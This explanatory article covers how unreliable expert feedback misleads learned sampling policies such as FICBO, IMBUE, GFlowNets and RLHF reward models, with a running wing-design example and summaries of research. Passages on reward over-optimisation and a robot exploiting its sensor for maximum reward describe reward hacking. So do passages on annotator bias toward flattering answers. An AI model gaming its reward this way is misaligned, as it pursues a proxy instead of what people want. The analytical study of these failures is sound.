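# Unreliable Expert Feedback in Learned Sampling Policies: How It Misleads Them and What Makes Them Robust

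## What is a learned sampling policy, and where does expert feedback enter it?

A learned sampling policy is a trained model that draws from a probability distribution to choose what to try or produce next, such as a laboratory experiment, a survey question, a molecule or an answer to a user. Researchers build such policies when each trial costs a lot or when there are far more possibilities than anyone could check. For example, *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Jain, Deleu and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate of 10⁶⁰ feasible small molecules.

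Because good measurements are scarce, people often steer the search with information from experts, which is easier to get. A chemist might rate candidates, a clinician might write down the drug response they expect, or an annotator might pick the better of two answers. Sometimes another model or a fast simulator replaces the human expert. The term "expert feedback" covers advice, scores, preferences and corrections from all these sources. It is distinct from the objective, which is the true quantity the policy should maximise or learn about.

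Expert feedback can be right in some parts of the design space and wrong in others, and the user doesn't know in advance which is which. *In-Context Black-Box Optimization with Unreliable Feedback* (Blumer, Martinelli and Kaski, 2026) mentions two examples. One is a chemical model that ignores a competing side reaction, which matters only in part of the design space. The other is accuracy on an easy image dataset, which ranks neural network designs differently from accuracy on a harder one.

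### A wing, and an expert who looks only at lift

One of Blumer and colleagues' test problems is simple enough to use as an example throughout. An engineer wants the wing cross-section with the highest ratio of lift to drag and can set three numbers. The angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wing meets the air, ranges from −2° to 15°. Thickness ranges from 8% to 20% of the chord, the distance from the front edge to the back. Camber, the curvature of the section, ranges from 0% to 6%. The policy receives a pool of 300 candidate wings and may test 30 of them. NeuralFoil, a neural network trained on about a million runs of an airfoil simulator, supplies the "true" ratio in place of a more demanding evaluation.

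The expert rates all 300 wings before the first test, but the rating is the lift alone.

Lift grows as the wing tilts upward, until the wing stalls. Drag stays low at moderate angles, then climbs sharply as the airflow separates from the surface. The lift-to-drag ratio therefore peaks at around 5° to 7°, while lift keeps rising well past that. In a made-up example, a wing with a lift coefficient of 1.0 and a drag coefficient of 0.01 has a ratio of 100. A steeper wing with a lift coefficient of 1.4 and a drag coefficient of 0.035 has a ratio of 40, but the expert prefers it because it has more lift. At small angles the expert gives good advice, because tilting the wing further raises both the lift and the ratio.

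### The definition, and four kinds of policy

In reinforcement learning, the study of how models learn from rewards, a policy takes in the current state and assigns a probability to every action open to it. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses this definition for language models, and it fits the wing task equally well. Write H for the history, meaning the choices made so far with their measured outcomes, and U for the expert feedback. The policy is then

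π(x | H, U) = the probability of choosing x next, given H and U.

In the wing example, a neural network computes one score for each remaining candidate. A softmax turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The system draws a wing, tests it, records the wing, its rating and its measured ratio in the history, removes it from the pool and starts again. Blumer and colleagues draw at random during training but take the most probable candidate when they evaluate the policy. A policy that always takes the most probable candidate is deterministic, a special case in which one choice has all the probability.

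Their system, FICBO (feedback-informed in-context black-box optimisation), is an optimiser: it should find a very good candidate in few trials.

A Bayesian experimental design policy instead aims to learn about something unknown. In *Deep Adaptive Design*, Foster, Ivanova and colleagues (2021) give the example of a survey on political opinions that adapts each question to the participant's earlier answers. The policy should maximise the expected information gain, which is the average fall in entropy (a measure of uncertainty) about the unknown over the experiment. Their network is deterministic and takes only the history as input. In *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) present IMBUE, a successor that samples its designs and also takes outside knowledge as input. The user can supply a histogram of beliefs about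 each unknown parameter, or data from earlier participants.

Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, sample objects in proportion to a reward. If one molecule has reward 3 and another has reward 1, the network should produce the first three times as often. It builds a molecule step by step, picking a fragment from a library and a place to attach it, until it selects an "exit" action. Jain and colleagues recommend proportional sampling over searching for the single best molecule, partly because the reward is usually an imperfect measure of what chemists care about, and a varied set of candidates is a hedge against its errors.

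With a language model, the prompt is the state and the whole completion is the action. In the standard set-up for training on human preferences, as Lambert describes it, one prompt and one completion make up an episode. Because there is no sequence of trials, there is no history of measured outcomes to compare with what an expert said.

### Paying for the choices in advance

The conventional way to search for a good wing is Bayesian optimisation, which starts afresh on every task. It needs a surrogate, a statistical model of the objective that is quick to evaluate. The surrogate is usually a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of points are jointly Gaussian. Given the wings tested so far, it yields a mean prediction μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for every untested wing x. The standard deviation is small near a tested wing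 and grows with distance.

An acquisition function then turns the two numbers into a score for how useful a test would be. One common choice is the upper confidence bound, μ(x) + κσ(x), where a larger κ directs more tests to unexplored regions. Another is expected improvement, the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best result so far, with shortfalls counted as zero. The method tests the wing with the highest score, refits the surrogate and repeats.

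All of that computation happens between one trial and the next. Bayesian experimental design requires even more, since each step must update the posterior (the distribution over the unknowns given the data) and then search for the design that maximises information gain, which is itself very hard to compute. Foster and colleagues point out that survey respondents will not wait for this between questions.

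Amortised methods shift computation from solving each task to training. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, explains that to amortise is to spread out costs, in this case the computation needed to solve many similar problems. A network trains once on a large family of tasks, and on a new task it needs only a forward pass, a single run of the inputs through the network. In Amos's image-modelling example, a trained network solves a batch of 1,024 problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality takes 8 seconds. FICBO took about 70 hours to train on one graphics processor, after which 100 complete searches on a benchmark function take about half a second. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023), a review, adds that a trained design policy can serve many runs of the same experiment.

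Besides being faster, a policy trained on whole sequences can learn to look ahead, whereas a method that picks the best next step each time can end up with a poor sequence. Foster and colleagues illustrate this with the task of placing two breakpoints on a line from 0 to 1 so that the segments are as even as possible. The step-by-step method puts the first breakpoint at 1/2 and then can do no better than 1/4 or 3/4 for the second, although the most even split is at 1/3 and 2/3.

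The weights of an amortised policy normally stay fixed after training, and the policy adjusts to a new task from its inputs alone, which is called in-context adaptation. Some methods, which Amos calls semi-amortised, also do a little optimisation on the new task. The drawback of fixed weights is that the policy has learned to respond only to the kinds of things its training tasks contained, and this applies to experts as well as wings. If every expert in training was accurate, the policy hasn't learned how to respond to an inaccurate one.

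### Where the learning signal comes from

Many of these policies learn by policy gradient. The idea is to let the policy act, score the result, and shift the weights so that choices with good results become more probable. The oldest version, REINFORCE, follows the direction

∇J = E[ (G − b) · ∇ log π(x | H, U) ],

summed over the steps of an episode. J is the expected total reward, and ∇ log π is the direction in weight space that makes the choice x more probable. G is the reward collected from that step onward, and b is a baseline such as the average reward in the batch. Subtracting b leaves the expected direction unchanged but makes the estimate from a limited number of samples much less erratic. One convenience is that nobody has to differentiate through the wind tunnel or the chemistry, because the environment's own behaviour does not depend on the weights and drops out of the derivative.

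The reward differs between methods. FICBO's reward is the amount by which a trial beats the best result so far. IMBUE's is the rise in the log-probability that a second, jointly trained part of the network assigns to the true value of the unknown. GFlowNets use a different kind of loss, which in the simplest version is the squared gap between log(π(y) · S) and log R(y), where R(y) is the reward of object y and S is a learned estimate of the total reward over all objects. When the gap is zero for every object, π is proportional to R.

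No formula gives the reward for a good answer to a user's question, so developers of language models ask people to compare answers. The usual way to turn pairwise preferences into numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a hidden score r and sets

P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_i − r_j))).

If one answer scores 1 point higher than another, a judge picks the higher-scored answer about 73% of the time. With a 2-point difference, this rises to about 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change these probabilities. A reward model is a network, usually a language model with a small extra output layer. It is trained to produce scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Policy-gradient training can then use its score as the reward for answers that no human has seen.

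### Two ways in, and two kinds of damage

Expert feedback can therefore enter a policy in two places. It can be U, an input to the trained policy at run time, as with the lift ratings or a clinician's beliefs. It can also shape the reward during training and so influence the policy's weights, as with annotators' preferences.

An error in a run-time input affects only one task, because the policy's weights don't change and the next task comes with its own feedback. The policy may also have evidence against the expert, since its history contains both ratings and measurements. If the expert's favourite wings, at 13° or 14°, turn out to have mediocre ratios, a suitably trained policy can shift its probability towards shallower angles for the remaining tests. It isn't guaranteed to do so, and it has little to check the expert against before the first few measurements. Zhao and colleagues warn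 that a policy that uses outside information uncritically can do worse than one that has none, an effect known as negative transfer.

An error in the training signal works differently. Suppose the reward in the policy-gradient formula is the true reward plus an error. If the error is the same for every choice, it acts as a baseline and doesn't change the expected direction of learning. If it is random and averages zero for every choice, it also cancels on average, although training becomes noisier and needs more samples. An error whose average depends on the choice is harmful, because it adds a term to the formula that raises the probability of whatever the expert overrates. More training doesn't remove this effect, because the policy is getting better at the wrong objective.

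If engineers trained a policy on many wing tasks, recording the true ratio in the history but rewarding lift, the policy would favour steep wings on every later task. The measured ratios in its input would not correct this, because training never rewarded a high ratio.

The effect of an error also depends on the training method. An error that adds the same amount to every reward is harmless to a policy gradient but distorts a GFlowNet. For example, if two molecules have true rewards of 1 and 3, the network should sample them 25% and 75% of the time. Adding 4 to both rewards changes those shares to roughly 42% and 58%.

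In practice, the reward can be several steps removed from the objective. In a molecule-design study that Jain and colleagues describe, simulating how a molecule docks with the target protein took several minutes, which was too slow for training, so the reward came from a neural network fitted to the docking scores of 300,000 molecules. The docking score only approximates how strongly a molecule binds, and strong binding alone does not make a useful drug, since the molecule may also bind to other proteins and be toxic. An error at any of these steps can affect the policy's weights.

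Language models trained with reward models have the same problem. Lambert calls the reward model a proxy objective and warns of over-optimisation, in which a policy keeps gaining reward without getting better at what people wanted. The usual safeguard is a penalty on the distance between the new policy and the model it started from. The penalty limits how far the policy can follow a faulty reward, but gives no information about where the reward is wrong.

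Unreliable feedback can reach a single system both through its training signal and through its input. For example, annotators' preferences shape a language model's weights during training, and a user may later type a mistaken hint into the prompt. In FICBO, the expert's ratings enter only as an input. Its training tasks are simulated, so the reward comes from the true objective even when the simulated expert is badly wrong.

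## Which expert errors mislead a policy, and which can it detect?

An expert's error misleads a policy only if it changes what the policy chooses. An engineer who overstates every wing's lift-to-drag ratio by 30 points still ranks the best wing first. But an engineer who is right about most wings may overrate one so badly that the policy chooses it.

The table gives made-up ratios for four wings at different angles of attack, with ratings from six experts who each err in a different way. Regret here is the best available ratio, 100, minus the true ratio of the wing the expert ranks first.

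| | 2° | 6° | 10° | 14° | Ranked first | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True ratio | 70 | 100 | 75 | 40 | 6° | 0 |
| Random noise | 78 | 94 | 71 | 47 | 6° | 0 |
| Constant shift | 100 | 130 | 105 | 70 | 6° | 0 |
| Competence only below 8° | 70 | 100 | 120 | 55 | 10° | 25 |
| Attention to an irrelevant factor | 110 | 100 | 75 | 40 | 2° | 30 |
| Smooth but wrong ranking | 55 | 100 | 130 | 140 | 14° | 60 |
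| Deliberate inversion | 70 | 40 | 65 | 100 | 14° | 60 |

The expert swayed by an irrelevant factor, familiarity, adds 40 points to the 2° wing because it resembles one they have built before. The engineer who looks only at lift produces a smooth but wrong ranking by scoring each wing at 100 times its lift coefficient. The inverting expert subtracts each true ratio from 140.

### What each error does to the choice

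Random noise is error that is independent from one rating to the next and averages zero. It mostly reverses the order of wings with similar ratios, such as those at 2° and 10°. Suppose two wings have ratios of 100 and 90, and the error in each rating has a standard deviation of 10. The expert then ranks the worse wing first 24% of the time. If the engineer averages 25 separate ratings of each wing, the standard deviation falls to 2, and the worse wing ranks first about once in 5,000 comparisons.

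A constant shift in the expert's ratings doesn't change their order, but it misleads a policy that compares ratings with measurements. After measuring 100 at 6°, a policy that trusted the rating of 105 at 10° would waste a trial there. The policy can detect the error with a few tests, because the gap between rating and measurement is the same everywhere.

Errors are harder to detect when the expert is accurate in only one region. A policy that checks the expert at 2° and 6° finds perfect agreement, which gives it no evidence against the rating at 10°. One of Blumer and colleagues' test problems has such an expert. The aim is to maximise the yield of B, which forms from A and then reacts further, but the expert reports only how much of A has reacted. At first, the yield of B rises as more A reacts. Later, B itself reacts away, so a higher report from the expert goes with a lower yield.

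Human annotators are known to be swayed by irrelevant factors. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, varied the assertiveness of answers written by language models and found that an assertive tone skewed how many factual errors annotators perceived. An expert's preference for familiar shapes can look like random noise across a pool of wings, since familiarity is unrelated to the ratio. But asking the same expert again doesn't remove the error, because they misjudge each wing the same way every time.

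When a ranking is smooth but wrong, its error changes gradually across the design space, so no single rating looks out of place beside those of neighbouring wings. The same smoothness helps once measurements arrive, because the error at 14° is a good guide to the error at 13°, which it would not be if the errors were erratic.

Deliberate inversion does the most damage to a policy that relies on the expert, but it is so regular that a policy that detects it can reverse the ranking. A cleverer opponent would rate most wings honestly and lie only about the best one. Blumer and colleagues build several of these distortions into the simulated experts they use for training.

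### Why more experts help with some errors and not others

Asking more people is the obvious remedy for unreliable advice. Suppose 25 annotators each label an item correctly with probability 0.7, and their errors are independent. The majority is right whenever at least 13 of them are, which has probability

Σ C(25, k) · 0.7ᵏ · 0.3²⁵⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.983, summed over k from 13 to 25.

Individuals are wrong on 30% of items and the majority on fewer than 2%.

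Now suppose that all 25 experts have the same training and the same blind spot, so that they are all right on 70% of items and all give the same wrong answer on the other 30%. The majority is then only 70% accurate, and a thousand such experts would do no better. Their errors can't be detected from disagreement, because the votes are unanimous on every item. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) points out that majority voting implicitly assumes that annotators are independent and equally reliable.

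Real groups fall between these two cases. If n experts' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the group is worth roughly

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent experts. With ρ = 0 this gives n, and with ρ = 1 it gives 1. For any positive ρ it can never exceed 1/ρ, however many experts join.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation between the errors of nine language models from seven model families. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether one sentence implied the other, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 human annotators served as the correct answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent ones. Adding more similar judges could not raise that number above 2.6.

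Voting helped a little, as the panel was right on 72.0% of items and the average judge on about 67.5%. But the best single judge reached 71.8%, and Kohli calculated that independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The models all gave the same verdict on 319 items, and 29 of those verdicts were wrong. Some of these errors are close calls, since Kohli deliberately included many items on which the human annotators disagreed.

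The pattern also appears where the right answer is less open to dispute. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though for 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer.

Choosing more varied judges helps, but only to a limited extent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more alike among models from the same developer and among more accurate models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), pairs of judges that differed only in training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. The paper's main panel of ten judges was equivalent to 3.5 independent ones.

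### Why feedback alone cannot reveal a systematic bias

A policy that sees nothing but the lift-only expert's ratings can't tell whether the expert is biased. The same ratings could come from an unbiased expert if the ratio rises all the way to 14°, or from a biased one if the ratio peaks at 6°. Because the policy must behave the same way in both cases, it will choose badly in one of them, and collecting more ratings doesn't help.

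Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) prove a general version in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. Let R(s) be the true reward in situation s, between 0 and 1, and let a corruption function C turn it into the reward that the agent observes, C_s(R(s)). Now take a second world with the opposite true reward, R′(s) = 1 − R(s), and the corruption C′_s(x) = C_s(1 − x). The agent observes

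C′_s(R′(s)) = C_s(1 − (1 − R(s))) = C_s(R(s)),

which is exactly what it observed before. It therefore acts identically in the two worlds, and whatever true reward it gains in one it misses in the other. If every kind of corruption is possible, the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy there is. In one of their examples, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reward. Without further information, it can't tell whether the shower reward is false or the reward for baking a cake is.

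*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that a preference for simple explanations does little to distinguish an honest expert from a perverse one when the task is to infer what people want from what they do. A person who always picks the option they value most behaves exactly like someone with the opposite values who always picks the option they value least. The second person's description is only slightly longer, because it needs just two extra minus signs.

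Statisticians can estimate annotators' accuracy without knowing any true labels. The standard method, which Dawid and Skene introduced in the 1970s, uses the pattern of agreement between annotators. If three annotators label yes-or-no items with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and their errors are independent, the three pairs agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of items. An analyst can work backwards from those percentages to the accuracies, but accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would produce the same percentages. The analyst therefore has to assume that annotators mostly do better than chance. The method also relies on independence, so it would rate 25 experts with a shared blind spot as excellent.

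The policy needs information from outside the feedback to break the tie, such as a measured outcome or a second source that it has grounds to trust. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent can learn the true reward of a situation if it receives at least one report from a source known to be sound. Without one, it needs more than 2q reports when at most q sources are corrupt. With one corrupt source, three reports are enough, because the two correct reports outvote the corrupt one. But the agent has to know q, and it can't infer q from agreement among the sources.

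The same need arises with preference data. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that bias is difficult to measure when human feedback is the only source of reward, and suggests comparing the feedback with a reference set of known labels. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) applies this idea to two common biases, towards long answers and towards answers that flatter or agree with the user. The researchers flipped 6.56% of the labels in a dataset to favour long answers and, in a separate test, 4.17% to favour flattering ones. They then looked for the flipped labels by estimating how each label affected the model's performance on a small validation set. They had to choose a validation set free of the bias, because one that also favoured long answers would have made the bad labels look good.

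### The price of checking

In the wing task the policy does get measurements, but each one uses up a trial, and the expert influences which wings are tested. The policy soon tests a wing that the expert overrates and detects the error, but it may never test one that the expert underrates.

Cheung and Lyu (2024), in *Leveraging (Biased) Information*, turn this into an impossibility result. They study a multi-armed bandit, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and receives a random reward. The learner also has old records from a related setting, such as American sales figures before a product launch in Singapore. They compare two cases with identical records. In the first, the records are accurate, and arm 1 is better than arm 2 by a small margin, T^(−β), where T is the number of rounds and β is between 0 and 1/2. In the second, arm 2 is slightly better, so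 the records wrongly favor arm 1.

The benchmark is the bandit version of the upper-confidence-bound rule, which ignores the records. A policy can beat it substantially in the world with accurate records only by rarely choosing arm 2, which leaves too little evidence to detect the other world. In that other world, the policy's regret grows at least in proportion to T^(1−β). With β = 1/4, that is T^(3/4), while the benchmark's regret grows roughly as √T. Unlimited records don't change this result. *Best Arm Identification with Possibly Biased Offline Data* (2025) finds the same obstacle to identifying the best arm in as few trials as possible. In both settings, the learner needs extra information, such as a limit on how biased the records can be.

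### Three wrong answers in a row

When measurements are available, Bayes' rule shows how quickly they should change a policy's estimate of an expert's reliability. Suppose an expert compares pairs of wings, and the policy then measures both wings in each pair. The policy initially assigns equal probability to the expert being good, random or inverted. A good expert's comparisons match the outcomes with probability 0.8, a random expert's with probability 0.5 and an inverted expert's with probability 0.2. The first three comparisons are all wrong.

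Each kind of expert makes three mistakes in a row with a different probability:

- Good: 0.2³ = 0.008
- Random: 0.5³ = 0.125
- Inverted: 0.8³ = 0.512

Dividing each number by their sum, 0.645, gives posterior probabilities of about 0.01, 0.19 and 0.79. The chance that the next comparison will be right is 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.19 × 0.5 + 0.79 × 0.2, or about 0.27, so the policy should now favor the opposite of the expert's answer.

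An expert who is usually wrong can thus be as useful as one who is usually right. If an expert's comparisons match outcomes with probability r, their statement that A is better than B multiplies the odds that A is better by r / (1 − r). This factor is 4 for the good expert and 1/4 for the inverted expert, which is equally strong evidence in the opposite direction. It is 1 for the random expert, whose statement leaves the odds unchanged.

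Raykar and Yu, in *Ranking annotators for crowdsourced labeling tasks*, score annotators on the same principle. The score is (α + β − 1)², where α is the share of positive items that the annotator labels correctly and β is the share of negative items labeled correctly. An annotator with α = β = 0.8 scores 0.36, as does one with α = β = 0.2, while one who guesses by coin flip scores 0. *Evaluating Crowdsourcing Participants in the Absence of Ground-Truth* (2016) reports the same symmetry in simulations with annotators who flip the true label at different rates. The least useful annotator flipped half the labels.

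How soon a policy should reverse an expert's advice depends on how common inverted experts are. If the initial probabilities are 0.90 for good, 0.09 for random and 0.01 for inverted, three mistakes change them to about 0.31, 0.48 and 0.22. The expert's next comparison is then right with probability 0.53, so the policy should mostly ignore the expert.

The calculation also assumes that each comparison is separate evidence, and that one number describes the expert's reliability across all wings. The lift-only expert breaks both assumptions. In the table, it gets all three comparisons among the wings at 6°, 10° and 14° wrong. But ranking 14° above 10° and 10° above 6° implies ranking 14° above 6°, so the third mistake adds no information. A policy that concluded that the expert was inverted would search among the lowest-rated wings, at 2° and below, where the expert's advice to tilt the wing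 further was correct.

### Mistaken and adversarial experts in an experiment

In *Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert* (2025), Jarne Ornia, Dyer and colleagues tested what happens to a learner that trusts its expert completely. The learner uses Thompson sampling, a method for bandits. It keeps a probability for each world it might be in, draws one world according to those probabilities, takes the best action for that world, and updates the probabilities based on the result. It therefore picks each action with a probability equal to its current belief that the action is best. The learner has no trained network, but its beliefs are explicit, so we can easily trace how bad advice harms it.

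There were 500 possible worlds, each with 50 actions. Each action produced an outcome, a whole number from −50 to 50, which was also the reward. The researchers generated each action's outcome distribution by adding random noise to a uniform one, so the worlds were hard to tell apart. All worlds were equally likely at the start. Before its first action, the learner received a batch of the expert's outcomes, but not the actions that produced them. It assumed that every outcome came from the best action, and favoured the worlds whose best action was likely to produce such outcomes.

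With 2,000 outcomes from an honest expert, the learner had almost no regret from the start. But an honest expert's data made no difference in a variant where every world had the same set of outcome distributions, only assigned to different actions. The best action had the same outcome distribution in every world, so its outcomes gave no clue about which action it was.

The researchers then corrupted the expert in two ways. The "mistaken" expert sometimes supplied an outcome of the best action, and otherwise an outcome of a randomly chosen other action. The "adversarial" expert was also sometimes truthful, but otherwise supplied outcomes typical of the best action in a false world. This false world was the one whose best action would earn the least in the true world.

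At worst, the mistaken expert gave no improvement over having no expert. As the share of honest outcomes rose, the learner's average regret per round still fell to zero, though much more slowly than with a fully honest expert. With the adversarial expert and a low share of honest outcomes, regret rose above that of a learner with no expert data. When most outcomes were honest, regret again fell to zero.

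A smaller example with two worlds shows why the adversary is worse. Suppose that in the true world, the best action produces outcome A 80% of the time and outcome B 20% of the time. In the false world, these rates are reversed. Each A multiplies the odds of the true world by 4, and each B divides them by 4. Both experts are honest 30% of the time.

When the mistaken expert isn't being honest, A and B are equally likely, so A makes up 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 59% of the outcomes overall. A batch of 25 has on average 4.5 more As than Bs. Random errors therefore weaken the evidence, but the odds still favour the true world by about 4^4.5, or 500 to 1.

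When the adversary isn't honest, it produces A only 20% of the time, so the overall share of A falls to 38%. A batch of 25 now has on average 6 more Bs than As, which makes the odds 4⁶, or about 4,000 to 1, in favour of the false world. A learner with no expert starts at even odds. The deceived learner must gather enough evidence of its own to cancel the false odds, and in the meantime it keeps taking an action that the adversary selected for being bad. A larger batch makes this worse: with 50 outcomes, the odds would be about 17 million to 1.

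In this example, the adversary succeeds whenever it is honest less than half the time. Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that such a threshold exists more generally, though its position depends on the problem. Past the threshold, with unlimited expert data, the learner becomes certain of the wrong world and its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If the batch of expert data is limited, the learner usually still gives the true world some probability, so its own measurements can eventually correct the mistake, provided the action it keeps taking has different outcomes in the two worlds.

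Random errors can also do lasting damage to a learner that doesn't expect them. In another experiment, the expert took the best action half the time and a random action otherwise, and the learner chose each round whether to learn from its own result or the expert's. In one version, the true best action always produced the outcome 2. A learner that assumed the expert always took the best action had high regret throughout. This may be because a single expert outcome other than 2 would make the learner give the true world a probability of zero, which no later evidence could raise. Another learner, which also kept beliefs about how the expert chose its actions, detected the problem and switched to learning from its own results.

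## How does training on simulated unreliable experts work, and how well?

A policy trained only with accurate experts gains nothing from checking them, so Blumer and colleagues also simulate inaccurate ones. They trained FICBO on about 40 million artificial search problems, in 200,000 batches of 200, each problem with its own objective and expert. Some of these experts are excellent, many are right about only part of the problem, and a few are useless. They are drawn from a distribution called the feedback prior. Blumer and colleagues trained a separate policy on each of its two versions, additive and mixture.

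### Experts who see different inputs

The additive prior simulates an expert whose information differs from the optimiser's. Each candidate in a task is a list of numbers. The optimiser sees up to three of these numbers, the expert sees one or two others, and in some tasks they share one.

The task generator draws two independent random functions from Gaussian processes. The first, f_opt, depends on the inputs that only the optimiser sees, and the second, f_exp, depends on the expert's inputs. The objective combines them:

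f = ((1 − w) · f_opt + w · f_exp) / √((1 − w)² + w²).

The weight w is a random number between 0.25 and 1. The denominator keeps the variation in f the same size whatever w is. Before any distortion, the expert's rating of a candidate is f_exp, so this expert knows one part of the objective exactly and nothing about the rest.

If the two functions vary equally, the correlation between rating and objective is w / √((1 − w)² + w²). The correlation is 0.32 when w is 0.25, 0.71 when w is 0.5, and 1 when w is 1. The engineer who considers only lift resembles this kind of expert, since lift is part of the lift-to-drag ratio. However, the ratio divides by drag instead of adding a second term.

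The generator can also use a fitted model's predictions as the expert's ratings. In tasks with two or three optimiser inputs, it gives the expert 30 to 300 observations of the (possibly distorted) signal and fits a regression model to them. The optimiser never sees these observations. A quarter of them are spread evenly over the expert's inputs, and the rest fall in one to five clusters. This simulates an expert who has learned from past cases, and who is good on the kinds they have often seen but extrapolates elsewhere.

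### Experts who weigh factors wrongly

Under the mixture prior, the expert and the optimiser can see the same inputs, but the expert is wrong about what matters. The generator draws three "real" functions and up to five decoys. The objective is the sum of the real functions divided by √3, and the decoys don't affect it.

The expert's signal is a weighted sum that can include both kinds of function. It always includes the first real function, and it includes each of the others with probability 0.8. The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random positive shares that add up to 1. Blumer and colleagues chose a setting that makes lopsided shares common.

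Suppose there are three real functions and two decoys, all varying equally. If an expert gives the real functions shares of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 and one decoy 0.1, the expert's ratings have a correlation of 0.95 with the objective. If a second expert gives the real functions shares of 0.2, 0.1 and 0 and the decoys 0.6 and 0.1, the correlation is only 0.27. The second expert's ratings are just as smooth and consistent as the first's, so the problem can't be detected from the ratings alone.

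All the weights in both priors are positive, so the undistorted ratings, averaged over many tasks, never correlate negatively with the objective. A single task can still produce a negative correlation by chance, but the generator includes no expert whose ratings are inverted by design. This matters for one of the failures below.

### Distorting the signal

The generator next applies up to five bias operators, in a fixed order.

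| Order | Operator | Effect on the ratings | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Noise | Adds an independent error to each rating | Standard deviation up to 0.2 |
| 2 | Catastrophic failure | Replaces all ratings with an unrelated random function | – |
| 3 | Smooth bias | Adds a random smooth function | Maximum standard deviation between 0.2 and 1 |
| 4 | Local distortion | Raises or lowers ratings around one or two points | Height between 0.2 and 1 |
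| 5 | Constant shift | Adds the same number to every rating | Between −0.5 and 0.5 |

The random functions that make up the objective have an output scale of at most 1, so the largest of these distortions are as big as the objective. Catastrophic failure has a 5% probability, and smooth bias, local distortion and constant shift each have a 15% probability. Because the operators switch on independently, about 58% of training episodes (0.95 × 0.85³) have none of these four.

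Unlike the additive prior, the mixture prior also applies an operator called "knowledge-centre noise" to every expert, with a scale between 0 and 1. Blumer and colleagues say they set the hyperparameters arbitrarily because tuning them would have taken too much computation. This at least means they didn't fit the simulated experts to the test problems.

### From ratings to choices

FICBO is a transformer, a network that represents each item in its input as a token (a list of numbers) and lets tokens draw information from one another. In the wing task, each wing becomes a token of 32 numbers. Half of them encode the wing's three settings and the other half encode the expert's rating. If the policy has already tested the wing, the network adds an encoding of the measured ratio:

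- tested wing: [e_x(x), e_u(u)] + e_y(y)
- untested wing: [e_x(x), e_u(u)]

Here x is the settings, u is the rating, y is the measurement, and each e is a small network that learns its encoding in training. The tokens pass through three layers. Every token can draw on the tested wings, which have both ratings and measurements. It can also draw on the untested wings, so a wing's score can depend on how its rating compares with the other ratings in the pool.

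The result goes to two output parts, called heads. The policy head gives each untested wing the score that enters the softmax. The prediction head combines ten bell curves into a probability distribution for the wing's true ratio.

For the first 20,000 of the 200,000 training rounds, only the prediction head and the layers it shares with the policy head learn. The prediction head's loss is −log q(y), averaged over the pool and 100 extra points, where q(y) is the probability density it assigned to the true outcome y. Zhang, Blumer and colleagues explain in *In-Context Learning for Universal Bayesian Optimization* that the prediction head stabilises policy training by learning the objective's landscape.

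After that, the policy head trains as well, using REINFORCE with the loss

L_policy = −E[ (1/T) Σ_t log π(x_t | H_t, U) · R_t ].

T is the number of trials in the episode, which ranges from 10 to 20 during training. To compute R_t, Blumer and colleagues sum all improvements from step t onward, weighting an improvement k steps after t by 0.98ᵏ. They then subtract a baseline, which is the average of this sum at the same step over the 200 tasks in the batch, and divide the result by the standard deviation. The total loss is the prediction loss plus ten times the policy loss.

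The reward depends only on the true objective, so the ratings are useful to the policy only as far as they help it find better candidates.

### Where the trust comes from

No part of the network is a trust score, and no separate filter decides which ratings get through. There is a theoretical reason to expect something like trust to develop anyway. Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, study networks that learn to predict from simulated datasets, much as FICBO's prediction head does. The predictor with the lowest possible training loss is the Bayesian one:

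p(y | x, data) = Σ p(y | x, task) · p(task | x, data), summed over the tasks in the training distribution.

(The sum is an integral when the tasks form a continuum.) A task in FICBO includes an expert, so the best possible prediction weights each kind of expert in the feedback prior by how well that kind explains the ratings and measurements so far.

For example, suppose an expert is equally likely to be strong, with a correlation of 0.9 between rating and outcome, or weak, with a correlation of 0.3. Ratings and outcomes are in standard deviations from their averages. The expert rates a wing at 1.5, and its measured outcome is 0.5. The expected outcome is 1.35 with a standard deviation of 0.44 if the expert is strong, and 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.95 if the expert is weak. The measurement is about three times as probable under the weak expert, so the probability that the expert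 is strong falls from 50% to 25%. A second wing with the same rating and outcome, different enough from the first to count as separate evidence, lowers it to about 10%. After both measurements, the predicted outcome for a third wing rated 1.5 has dropped from 0.90 to 0.54, and a wing with a lower rating might now be the better choice.

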